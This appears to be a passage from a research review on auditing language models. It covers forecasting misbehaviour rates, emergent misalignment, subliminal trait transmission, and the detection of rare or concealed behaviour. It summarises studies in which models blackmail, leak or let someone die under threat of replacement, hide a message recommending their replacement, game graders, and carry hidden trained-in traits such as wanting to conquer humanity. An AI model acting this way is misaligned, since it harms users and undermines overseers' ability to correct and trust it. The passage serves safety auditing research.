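These explanations could also mislead. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

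The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of prediction. Mayne and colleagues asked about one answer the model had just given and tested a nearly identical case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across many prompts. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have access to what produces a single answer, but that nothing in any one reply represents how often the model behaves a certain way across a class of situations. Their experiments don't directly test this conjecture about the mechanism.

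Training might help a model predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how they had behaved. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the study found no broad transfer to other evaluations. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a tuned model's predictions could partly describe how it behaved before tuning. More hopefully, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain themselves described their current behaviour more accurately than their earlier behaviour, and more accurately than another model trained to explain them did. An auditor still has to measure a tuned model again before trusting its descriptions of itself.

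### Sampling on invented scenarios

If an auditor can't stage the real situation, watching the model in an imitation of it sounds safer than asking. Blandfort and Pawar gave GPT-5.5 a short description of each condition and had it write 25 scenarios. The model under test played through each one twice, and another model judged what it did. This was the most expensive method in the study, and its mean correlation was only 0.14. The results differ a lot between evaluations:

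| Behaviour (evaluation) | Self-description | Invented scenarios | Cross-model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong exam answer that earns more points (reward hacking) | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.89 |
| Answering correctly (capability) | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Abandoning a right answer (sycophancy) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Using a forbidden tool (PropensityBench) | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
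| Passing an airline customer to a human (τ² transfer) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Favouring some groups of people in decisions (DiscrimEval) | −0.11 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die (agentic misalignment) | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Breaking an airline's policy for a customer (τ² policy) | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.09 |

The exception is agentic misalignment, where the invented scenarios beat every other method, at 0.56. The agentic misalignment scenarios put the model in a company where a threat to replace it, or a conflict over its goals, gives it a reason to harm someone.

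Showing GPT-5.5 the full original prompts lowered the correlation to 0.27, contrary to what one would expect. It reproduced the look of the originals, such as an inbox full of emails, but rarely the combination of pressures that led models to misbehave. In the scenario in which someone dies, some models had let the person die in up to 85% of the original runs, but the models behaved well in nearly all the imitations. When GPT-5.5 had only a short description, it reduced the situation to the decision itself, which kept the conditions in roughly the right order.

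This explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the scenarios afterwards and concerns one of nine evaluations. An auditor who wants to rely on invented scenarios should first write some for conditions with known rates and check that the results rank those conditions in the right order.

### The model-specific share

The cross-model average predicts well wherever models resemble each other. To estimate how much is left over, Blandfort and Pawar calculate a model-specific share:

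1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the cross-model average, and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing r by c corrects for measurement error, and squaring the result gives the share of the reliable variation that the average accounts for. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the average accounts for 56% of the reliable variation, and the model-specific share is 44%.

The share was about 0.04 for capability and 0.10 for reward hacking. It was 0.62 for PropensityBench, 0.76 for DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's policy. Largely the same exam subjects are hard for different models, but each model has its own pattern of giving in to airline customers.

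A forecast can be accurate and still reflect nothing specific to the model. Someone who predicts that a model will do worse in the subjects where other models do worse will usually be right, but would have predicted the same for any other model. For example, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tests mathematics in many languages, used a formula based on a model's size and features of the language to predict individual models' scores in languages left out of the fit. The typical error was six percentage points, and the correlation was 0.96. The language features accounted for 92% of the variance between languages, but only 23% of the variance that came from particular models doing unusually well or badly in particular languages. The formula implied an English score of 75% for Apertus-70B, which actually scored 23%.

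The model-specific share depends on which other models are in the average. The 0.97 is also a rough figure, because the airline evaluations had only seven test conditions, and a correlation of zero across seven conditions has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.75. The capability and airline-policy evaluations still stayed at opposite ends of the range in both sets of conditions.

The model-specific share also leaves out a model's overall level. A model that lies exactly twice as often as the average in every condition has a correlation of 1 with the average and a model-specific share close to zero, but it is much less honest. The cross-model average was off by a mean of 18 percentage points, even though its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out.

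A model may be unable to report its own pattern even when the model-specific share is 0.97. After Blandfort and Pawar removed the part of the measured rates that the cross-model average predicted, self-descriptions correlated with the remainder at 0.04, which is compatible with zero. Predictions from the exact questions reached 0.12. Even this higher correlation may not reflect self-knowledge, since a careful reader could notice something in the questions that this group of models had missed.

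### Beliefs that carry over to new decisions

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had much more success in predicting individual decisions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- The model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- The model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify secret enemies, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf.
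- The model reads about a social science experiment and judges which of two groups had the higher average result.

Each case had 16 outputs, of which three were probability estimates and 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came with a rule in one of three framings. For example, the same threshold could be given as an instruction to screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%, a statement that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise.

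Smolin and Wilder assume that one hidden number z, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 outputs for a case. When the prompt implies a threshold τ, the probability of a yes is given by

logit P(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), β measures how sharply the model's decisions follow its belief, and α allows for a general leaning towards yes or no. Take a model with α = 0 and β = 3 (assumed figures) that believes a patient has a 15% chance of kidney disease. It will recommend screening 80% of the time if the threshold is 10%, and 26% of the time if the threshold is 20%.

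The researchers fitted the formula on some framings and domains and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from some of the model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variance (pooled R²), even when both the framing and the domain were new. By comparison, a forecast with a correlation of 0.53 explains at most 28%. Weaker models were much less predictable.

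For the best models, asking only for the probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. So a capable model can report something about itself that predicts its decisions, if it is asked what it thinks about a specific patient rather than how it tends to behave.

### Why the two results differ

Neither study ran the other's test, so the following explanations are interpretation, though some evidence bears on them.

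The most important difference is probably how close the known answers are to the predicted ones. Even in a new domain, Smolin and Wilder had some of the model's answers about the same patient or player. They carried over the relation between belief and decision from other domains, but took the belief from that case. Blandfort and Pawar's methods had to predict behaviour in a different condition.

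An early experiment by Ho, on models such as GPT-4 Turbo, supports this explanation. Ho used a model's answers to the most similar statements to predict whether it would agree with a new one. When the statements were very similar, this generally worked better than polling other models. When Ho put "Hitler mode:" in front of the new questions, most models' ordinary answers predicted their new answers poorly, and the models' answers tended to resemble each other more than before.

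Smolin and Wilder found that even a separate conversation about the same case loses some information. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning came before them. Probabilities that followed the same reasoning as a decision generally predicted it better than those that followed different reasoning.

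The decisions also differ. The belief tasks mostly tell the model which rule to follow, so one number can predict much of what it does, whereas the airline and forbidden-tool evaluations test whether it will follow the rule at all. A model that admits to blackmail also looks bad, unlike one that reports a 15% chance of kidney disease. Mayne and colleagues' results fit these differences, since explanations removed 43% of the predictors' errors on diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas, though the two sets of questions differ in other ways too.

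Finally, Smolin and Wilder didn't compare their predictions with a cross-model average. Capable models may well agree about which patients are likely to be ill, so the other eight models' decisions might have predicted the ninth's nearly as well. The R² of 0.6 to 0.8 shows that a model's answers are consistent with one another. It is still unknown how much of that consistency is particular to the model, but the researchers could probably find out from their existing data.

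### What carries over from other situations

Other models can also show how a behaviour in one subject relates to the same behaviour in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and then measured both that subject and others. If p is the rate in the trained subject and q the rate in another, the results lay close to a line:

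Φ⁻¹(q) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.5 (invented figures), a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 31% of the time. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 50% of the time.

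The researchers then fitted the line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. This is a good result for a method that needs only one measured rate from the new model, but it applies to models deliberately trained to misbehave. The slope can also vary between models. For unsafe answers about extreme sports and medicine, it was 0.16 for one model and 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. Fine-tuning only the last three layers generally gave a flatter line than fine-tuning the first three, and an auditor with black-box access can't tell which layers a developer trained.

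Sometimes the auditor needs to predict how a particular change to a situation will affect a model's behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where the model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended replacing it. The study varied 12 features of these workplaces independently and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the odds of misconduct.

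Giving the model a goal, or putting its goals in conflict with people's, raised the odds of misconduct in 92% of the cases with a clear effect. An auditor can therefore expect a goal conflict to make an untested model's conduct worse, but can't predict by how much. Irrelevant material in the prompt was associated with more misconduct in Anthropic's models and less in Meta's, and made almost no difference in Google's. An average across all the models would have hidden these differences, so the auditor needs results from the same model or at least the same family.

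These effects may differ in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues had to adjust the workplaces until misconduct appeared, and some models' outputs described the situation as a test.

### Forecasting a rate and checking the gain

An auditor can turn these results into a procedure:

1. Define the new situation closely enough to find or collect other models' rates in it, and average them. Leave out other settings of the same model, as Blandfort and Pawar did, because they would mix the model's own record into the average.
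2. Measure the model under test in several related situations where the other models' rates are also known. Calculate d, its average difference from the cross-model average.
3. Forecast the new rate as the cross-model average plus λd, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the average in the new situation is 30%, the model is usually 12 points below average, and λ is 0.5. The forecast is then 24%. A λ below 1 allows for noise in d and for the chance that the difference won't carry over.
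4. Choose λ by leaving out one group of related situations at a time and predicting it from the rest. If another method looks promising, such as a line fitted to other models or the model's own predictions, test it in the same way.
5. Set aside some groups of situations until the end, and use them once to compare the finished forecast with the plain cross-model average.
6. Report the gain, 1 − E₁/E₀, where E₁ is the forecast's average error and E₀ is the average error of the cross-model average. If the errors are 15 and 18 points, the gain is 17%. This has the same form as Mayne and colleagues' measure.

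The last step matters because a high correlation may come entirely from what all models share. The gain may well be zero or negative. When Blandfort and Pawar combined the cross-model average with models' own predictions from the exact questions, the correlation on their development conditions fell from 0.61 to 0.51 with equal weights and to 0.56 with fitted weights. They didn't test the adjustment for overall level in step 3, which has little effect on correlation, so the auditor has to test whether it helps. If it doesn't, the plain average is the better forecast.

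If nobody has tested other models in the situation, the auditor can show the model the exact prompts and ask what capable AI agents in general would do. In the study, this was as accurate as asking what the model itself would do, and it understated rates by 2 points on average instead of 9.

At a true rate of 50%, an estimate from five independent replies is off by about 19 points on average, close to the 18-point error of the cross-model average, and a larger sample is more accurate. When a question takes one short reply, the auditor should therefore sample the situation directly. Forecasting is more useful when each observation takes hours, or when the auditor wants to decide which of many situations to test first.

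## Finding a trained-in trait in unrelated outputs

Fine-tuning can cheaply give one model a trait that others lack, so results from other models are little help in finding it. The trait may have nothing to do with the subject of the training examples, and an auditor who hasn't seen those examples has to look for it in whatever outputs are available. About a dozen answers can be enough if the trait shows openly, but even thousands may not be enough if it shows only in the statistics of random-looking numbers.

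### A narrow lesson that spreads

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by training models to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code didn't do this, and neither did models trained on insecure code written for teaching. The teaching examples are the more informative control because the code was nearly the same and only the apparent intention differed.

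Misbehaviour of this kind is easy to find if it is common. If a share p of answers is affected, n independent answers include at least one bad one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When a fifth of answers are affected, 14 answers give a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the rate after fine-tuning was 27.7%, so ten answers would be enough for the same chance.

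The 14 answers should come from 14 different questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions produce misaligned answers more often than others. If half of all questions never produced a bad answer and the other half did so 40% of the time, the overall rate would still be a fifth. But an auditor who asked one randomly chosen question 14 times would see nothing wrong about half the time.

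One bad answer isn't proof either. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that gives only harmless answers has a 25% chance of having at least one of 14 marked harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same outputs. Its benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the original model, so that bad behaviour the original already had doesn't count as new. An auditor who can query the original model should make the same comparison.

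Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects unrelated outputs. The persona paper traces the effect to a few directions in the model's internal activity that exist before any fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced rates of up to 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence that the directions cause the misalignment.

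*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from the training data. It compares fine-tuning on answers written in an openly evil character with fine-tuning on answers that were merely wrong. The evil answers made two models much more malicious on other subjects, while the wrong answers left misalignment near zero. However, the judge counted only clear intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so it would not have flagged a model that had become carelessly wrong about everything.

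*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such explanations depend on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal activity. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still treats the question as open.

If the persona account is right, training on different subjects can produce the same behavior, since four unrelated subjects shared the same core of directions. An auditor who sees a model recommend violence to a bored user could conclude that something went wrong in its training, but not that the training was about code.

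### Links that training creates

When training on insecure code makes a model malicious, the change follows an association the model already had. Training can also create new associations. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Behavioral Couplings*, using invented characters that each had two behaviours with no natural connection. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends.

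For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. Hahm and colleagues mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary web text and trained a model to continue the mixed text. In 100 test replies afterwards, the model showed little or none of the first behaviour and never showed the second. They then used a system prompt that asked for the first behaviour but didn't mention the second. The table gives the average for Qwen3.5-9B over three wordings of this prompt, with 100 replies to each.

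| Behaviour the prompt asked for | Behaviour that came with it | After the documents | Without the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56.3% | 0% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 47.0% | 0% |
| Talking like a rubber duck | Urging users to drop human friends | 44.7% | 0% |

The rates varied a lot with the wording, from 21% to 62% for quantum mechanics. Fine-tuning had a similar effect to prompting. When the researchers trained two models on 1,000 examples of the first behaviour alone, the second behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It never appeared in models that had the same fine-tuning without the documents.

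At a rate of 44.7%, an auditor who knew what to ask would need only six replies for a 95% chance of seeing the second behaviour. But the auditor has to guess both behaviours in the pair. Their order matters too, because the link can run in only one direction. Fine-tuning a model to discourage friendships, for example, didn't make it talk like a duck. A list of 50 possible behaviours gives 2,450 ordered pairs, so testing each pair with six replies would take 14,700 replies.

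Even a long list could miss the link, because a near match often isn't enough. The model trained on the quantum documents expressed a wish to conquer humanity in 10% of replies after it was fine-tuned to take an interest in chemistry, and in none after it was fine-tuned to take an interest in artificial intelligence. Reading the training documents may not help much either. In another experiment, one set of documents linked behaviours A and B, and a second set linked B and C. Fine-tuning on A then brought out C in 64% to 100% of replies, although no document mentioned A and C together.

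These links were unusually strong by design, because the documents stated the connection outright and made up half of the training text. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar links form in ordinary large-scale training. Still, the experiment clearly shows that correlations across models are not always enough to infer one trait from another, since the link between owls and acacia trees would not appear in other models.

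### A preference carried by numbers

In both cases so far, the auditor can see the trait by asking about the right subject. Subliminal learning is harder to detect, because the trait passes from one model to another through text that doesn't seem to express it at all. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. The usual experiment has three stages:

1. A system prompt tells a model to love cats and think about them all the time. This model, the teacher, continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every reply that isn't a properly formatted list.
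2. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model without the system prompt, on about 10,000 of these replies.
3. They ask the student for its favourite animal in many different wordings. As a control, they ask a second student that learned from numbers written by an ordinary copy of the model.

The student often picks up the teacher's preference. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed this for animals and extended it to actors and politicians. When the teacher's prompt favoured Donald Trump, the Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect also appeared, but more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers.

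The effect was far from universal. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait, and Qwen students whose teacher favored elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did.

### How numbers can teach a love of cats

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity like those Vennemeyer and colleagues used to change how much a model praises its users. The teacher's vector is the difference between the teacher's average activity with the cat prompt and with a neutral prompt.

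Adding this vector makes a model favour cats. It also has side effects specific to that model, including slight changes in which numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the side effects. A student that learns to reproduce them does so partly by learning the vector, which makes it favour cats too.

Several experiments support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher but kept the cat prompt, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the preference. When they added the vector without the prompt, the numbers did transmit the preference. The vectors also predicted which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. Students didn't learn a preference for the four animals whose vectors never made the model name them.

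The account also explains why teacher and student usually have to be copies of the same model, because another model's numbers have different side effects. But it doesn't explain all of the learned behaviour, since undoing the change along the student's own vector removed only part of it, though more than half, in the main experiments.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found the vector only in some students. The student's internal activity shifted in the vector's direction when they had given the teacher its preference by adding the vector, but not when they had used a system prompt, although the preference transferred comparably well or better with the prompt. The choice of vector may explain part of the disagreement, since Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the system prompt itself causes, whereas Hadley and Gultepe used the shift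 from asking the model to talk about the animal. That wouldn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed when they tried to learn a vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers.

They do agree that the link between cats and particular numbers is largely accidental. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights before making both teacher and student from it. If the link depended on meaning, such as cats having nine lives, the noise should have weakened the transfer from teacher to student. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

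### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA's rank sets how many independent directions of change these weights allow in each part of the model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect grew as the rank increased, then weakened at higher ranks. It was strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no effect when they trained all the weights in any of the three models they tried.

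The best evidence against the title's claim is in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, without LoRA. The effect became stronger, and it appeared even in two Llama models that had shown very little of it under the usual method. So LoRA isn't necessary, but the choice of which weights to train clearly matters.

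The result also depends on the system prompt used during the test. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named wolves in 97.9% of replies under the same prompt, 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. An auditor who tested only the default prompt would have concluded that the student had no preference for wolves.

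### Reading the trait from the numbers

The numbers must contain some information about the teacher's preference for cats, or the student couldn't learn it, but an auditor may not be able to find it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from those of an ordinary model, and its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues also asked other language models to judge the data, without success.

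An AUC of 0.53 measures how well the classifier distinguishes single sequences. If the 0.53 reflects a real difference and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, averaging them over roughly 1,000 sequences would separate the two sources with a 5% error rate in each direction. But this classifier had been given labelled numbers from the panda-loving teacher, so it could at best help an auditor confirm a suspicion about pandas. An auditor with no suspicion would need labelled examples for every trait worth considering.

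Hu and colleagues found a way to do without labels. They look for the system prompt that makes the numbers most probable. For a candidate prompt s, they compute the loss

L(s) = average of −log P(numbers | question, s)

using the original model. With unlimited data and no filtering, this equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the replies under the true prompt and those under s. The divergence is zero for the true prompt, so no other prompt can have a lower loss.

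Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the SALVE method starts with 128 adjustable vectors in place of the system prompt and tunes them until they fit the numbers well. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words. Because the model often produces a stock phrase instead, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions with the lowest loss.

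Given numbers generated by Qwen2.5-7B, SALVE named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs. An earlier method that also has the model describe tuned vectors in words succeeded in seven runs, and none of the seven methods without that step ever succeeded. One of those methods used GPT-5.4-mini to propose prompts after seeing examples of the data and the scores of earlier attempts. SALVE also named the animal from the numbers of teachers whose students had learned nothing, which suggests that those students failed because of how they were trained.

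The method also works for more worrying traits. Hu and colleagues used a "sycophantic" system prompt to select 25,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies from an existing collection of 740,000. The selected pairs looked unrelated to sycophancy, but training on them made models from several families more sycophantic. For most of those models, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which another language model could guess the trait. Prompts from randomly selected pairs almost never revealed the trait.

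All of this takes far more than a small sample. SALVE had 10,000 sequences and the weights of the model that generated them. Student models also train on about 10,000 sequences, often going through them several times. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model that reads both text and images, and measured how far the student's internal representation of unrelated pictures moved towards the trait. The average shift was 0.81% of the full distance after 10,000 sequences and 5.44% after 100,000.

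Checking a good guess may take much less data. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the average loss was 0.516 under Qwen's default system prompt and 0.410 under the prompts that had produced the numbers. If these are averages per token, as is usual, the gap of 0.106 estimates the divergence per token. The rule from the first section then gives 4.6/0.106, or about 43 tokens (one or two sequences), to tell the two prompts apart at the 1% level.

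Some of the gap may be unrelated to animals, since an unusual system prompt can also change how a model lays out its numbers. Telling a cat prompt from a dog prompt would probably take longer. Even so, the contrast with the classifier is large. What the original model would have written after the same question provides a baseline for each number, which the classifier lacked.

### Reading the trait from the student

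More often, the auditor has the student but not the numbers it was trained on. Asking the student about its favourite animals or colours will then show that something has changed, but the answer may point to the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald".

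The student may also learn the subject of a trait without the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did carry over for crimson, which students called their favourite colour 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it. An auditor who finds that a student is unexpectedly fond of cats therefore can't be sure that its teacher was too.

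The student's weights are more informative about the trait than its answers are. Amjith and colleagues scored each of 12,688 English words by how strongly the LoRA update pushes the model's activity towards that word. The teacher's trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. When there were only 30 candidates to rank, this method put the trait first for 25 students, compared with five when candidates were ranked by the change in the probability of the student's answers.

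These traits are all single words or short phrases, which probably makes them easier to find. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) audited finished models and also recovered traits tied to particular words. But none of its audits of the finished model detected a behaviour that training had stored deeper in the network.

### Yes-or-no answers to nonsense

A model can also pick up a trait from its own unrelated answers without any training. In an experiment described in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025), a system prompt gave a model either a well-behaved persona or one that gives dangerous advice on a single subject, such as medicine. The model answered some questions about safety, then had to answer "Yes" or "No" to nonsense questions such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?"

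The researchers selected the questions for which the probability of a yes differed most between the two personas, and paired each with the answer that was more likely under one persona than under the other. They then put this list at the start of a new conversation that contained neither the persona nor the advice. In most cases, answers from the dangerous persona made dangerous advice more probable than random answers to the same questions did.

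In Mistral Small 24B the effect extended to all the safety subjects, while in Llama 3.1 8B only the medical persona reliably affected every subject. When the researchers removed Mistral's persona prompt before asking the nonsense questions but left the dangerous advice in the conversation, its answers unexpectedly pushed the next conversation towards safer advice. Radmard suggests the model became defensive after seeing advice it couldn't account for.

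The experiment shows that a model can use information in its own answers that a person reading them would almost certainly miss. Someone who doesn't know how often the model says yes under each persona can't learn anything from a yes to the question about teaspoons. The experiment doesn't show that a few ordinary yes-or-no answers will reveal a bad persona, because the researchers chose both the questions and the answers to make the signal as strong as possible. They also measured the signal's effect through the probabilities of prepared replies, which is more sensitive than waiting for the model to give dangerous advice.

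An auditor who can run the same model under both personas can measure those rates, and then has to recognize which persona produced a given set of answers. If a typical question gets a yes 60% of the time under one persona and 40% under the other (invented figures), about 57 independent answers would tell the two apart at the 1% level. This method requires the auditor to have already thought of the right persona.

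## Rare, triggered and concealed behaviour

A dozen or so answers can expose a trait that appears in a fifth of a model's replies. But some of the behaviours that matter most appear once in 10,000 conversations, or only under a condition the auditor hasn't thought of. In those cases the auditor will usually see nothing wrong, and has to decide how reassuring that is.

### What a clean sample rules out

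If a model misbehaves with probability p, n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Highest rate still allowed | Bad outcomes per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
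| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The 3/n bound means that a model with a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n, so an auditor with good reason to expect the behaviour should stay suspicious for longer.

The judge matters too. If it recognises only half of the bad replies, the bound doubles to 6/n.

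The bound also holds only for the kinds of prompts the auditor sampled, so clean answers about cooking give no bound for questions about medicine. Even with a representative sample, the bound applies to the average over all conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about combining medicines, and the model gives dangerous advice in 10% of those. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000, which 30,000 clean answers would barely rule out, but people who ask about combining medicines face a 10% risk of dangerous advice.

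### Sampling from real conversations

The most direct way to get representative prompts is to take them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

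Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated service and the real one.

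Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in 0.003% or more of conversations, and they found none after release. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of 0.003% takes 100,000 conversations without such misbehaviour. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

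Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent traffic.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

Sending many prompts once each is the best way to estimate an average, but it reveals little about the risk from any single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

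The judge's errors could explain part of this rise. A judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model never complied. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes such errors less often than that.

Repeating every prompt 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, draw k replies from this altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

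estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, p is the reply's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. The original model's rate of harmful replies is then 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.

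This method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires the model's weights.

The estimates can also vary greatly with wording. Phi-4's probability of a harmful reply to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the riskiest of 25 ordinary rewordings. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the same request worded differently.

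### Searching for unusual prompts

An auditor with only black-box access can't alter the model, but can search for prompts that bring out extreme behaviour. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RareTrap, which estimates how often a model's replies are extremely long or repetitive:

1. The auditor draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small second model, where every token has a position. Replacing each point with the nearest token gives a prompt.
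2. The auditor sends 1,000 such prompts to the model under test and scores each reply, for example by its length.
3. The 100 highest-scoring prompts set a threshold, which about a tenth of random prompts would reach.
4. The auditor makes small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts and keeps a change only if the new reply still reaches the threshold. After 900 more calls, this gives 1,000 prompts that represent the top tenth.
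5. The auditor repeats the last two steps with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the current prompts reach the target score.

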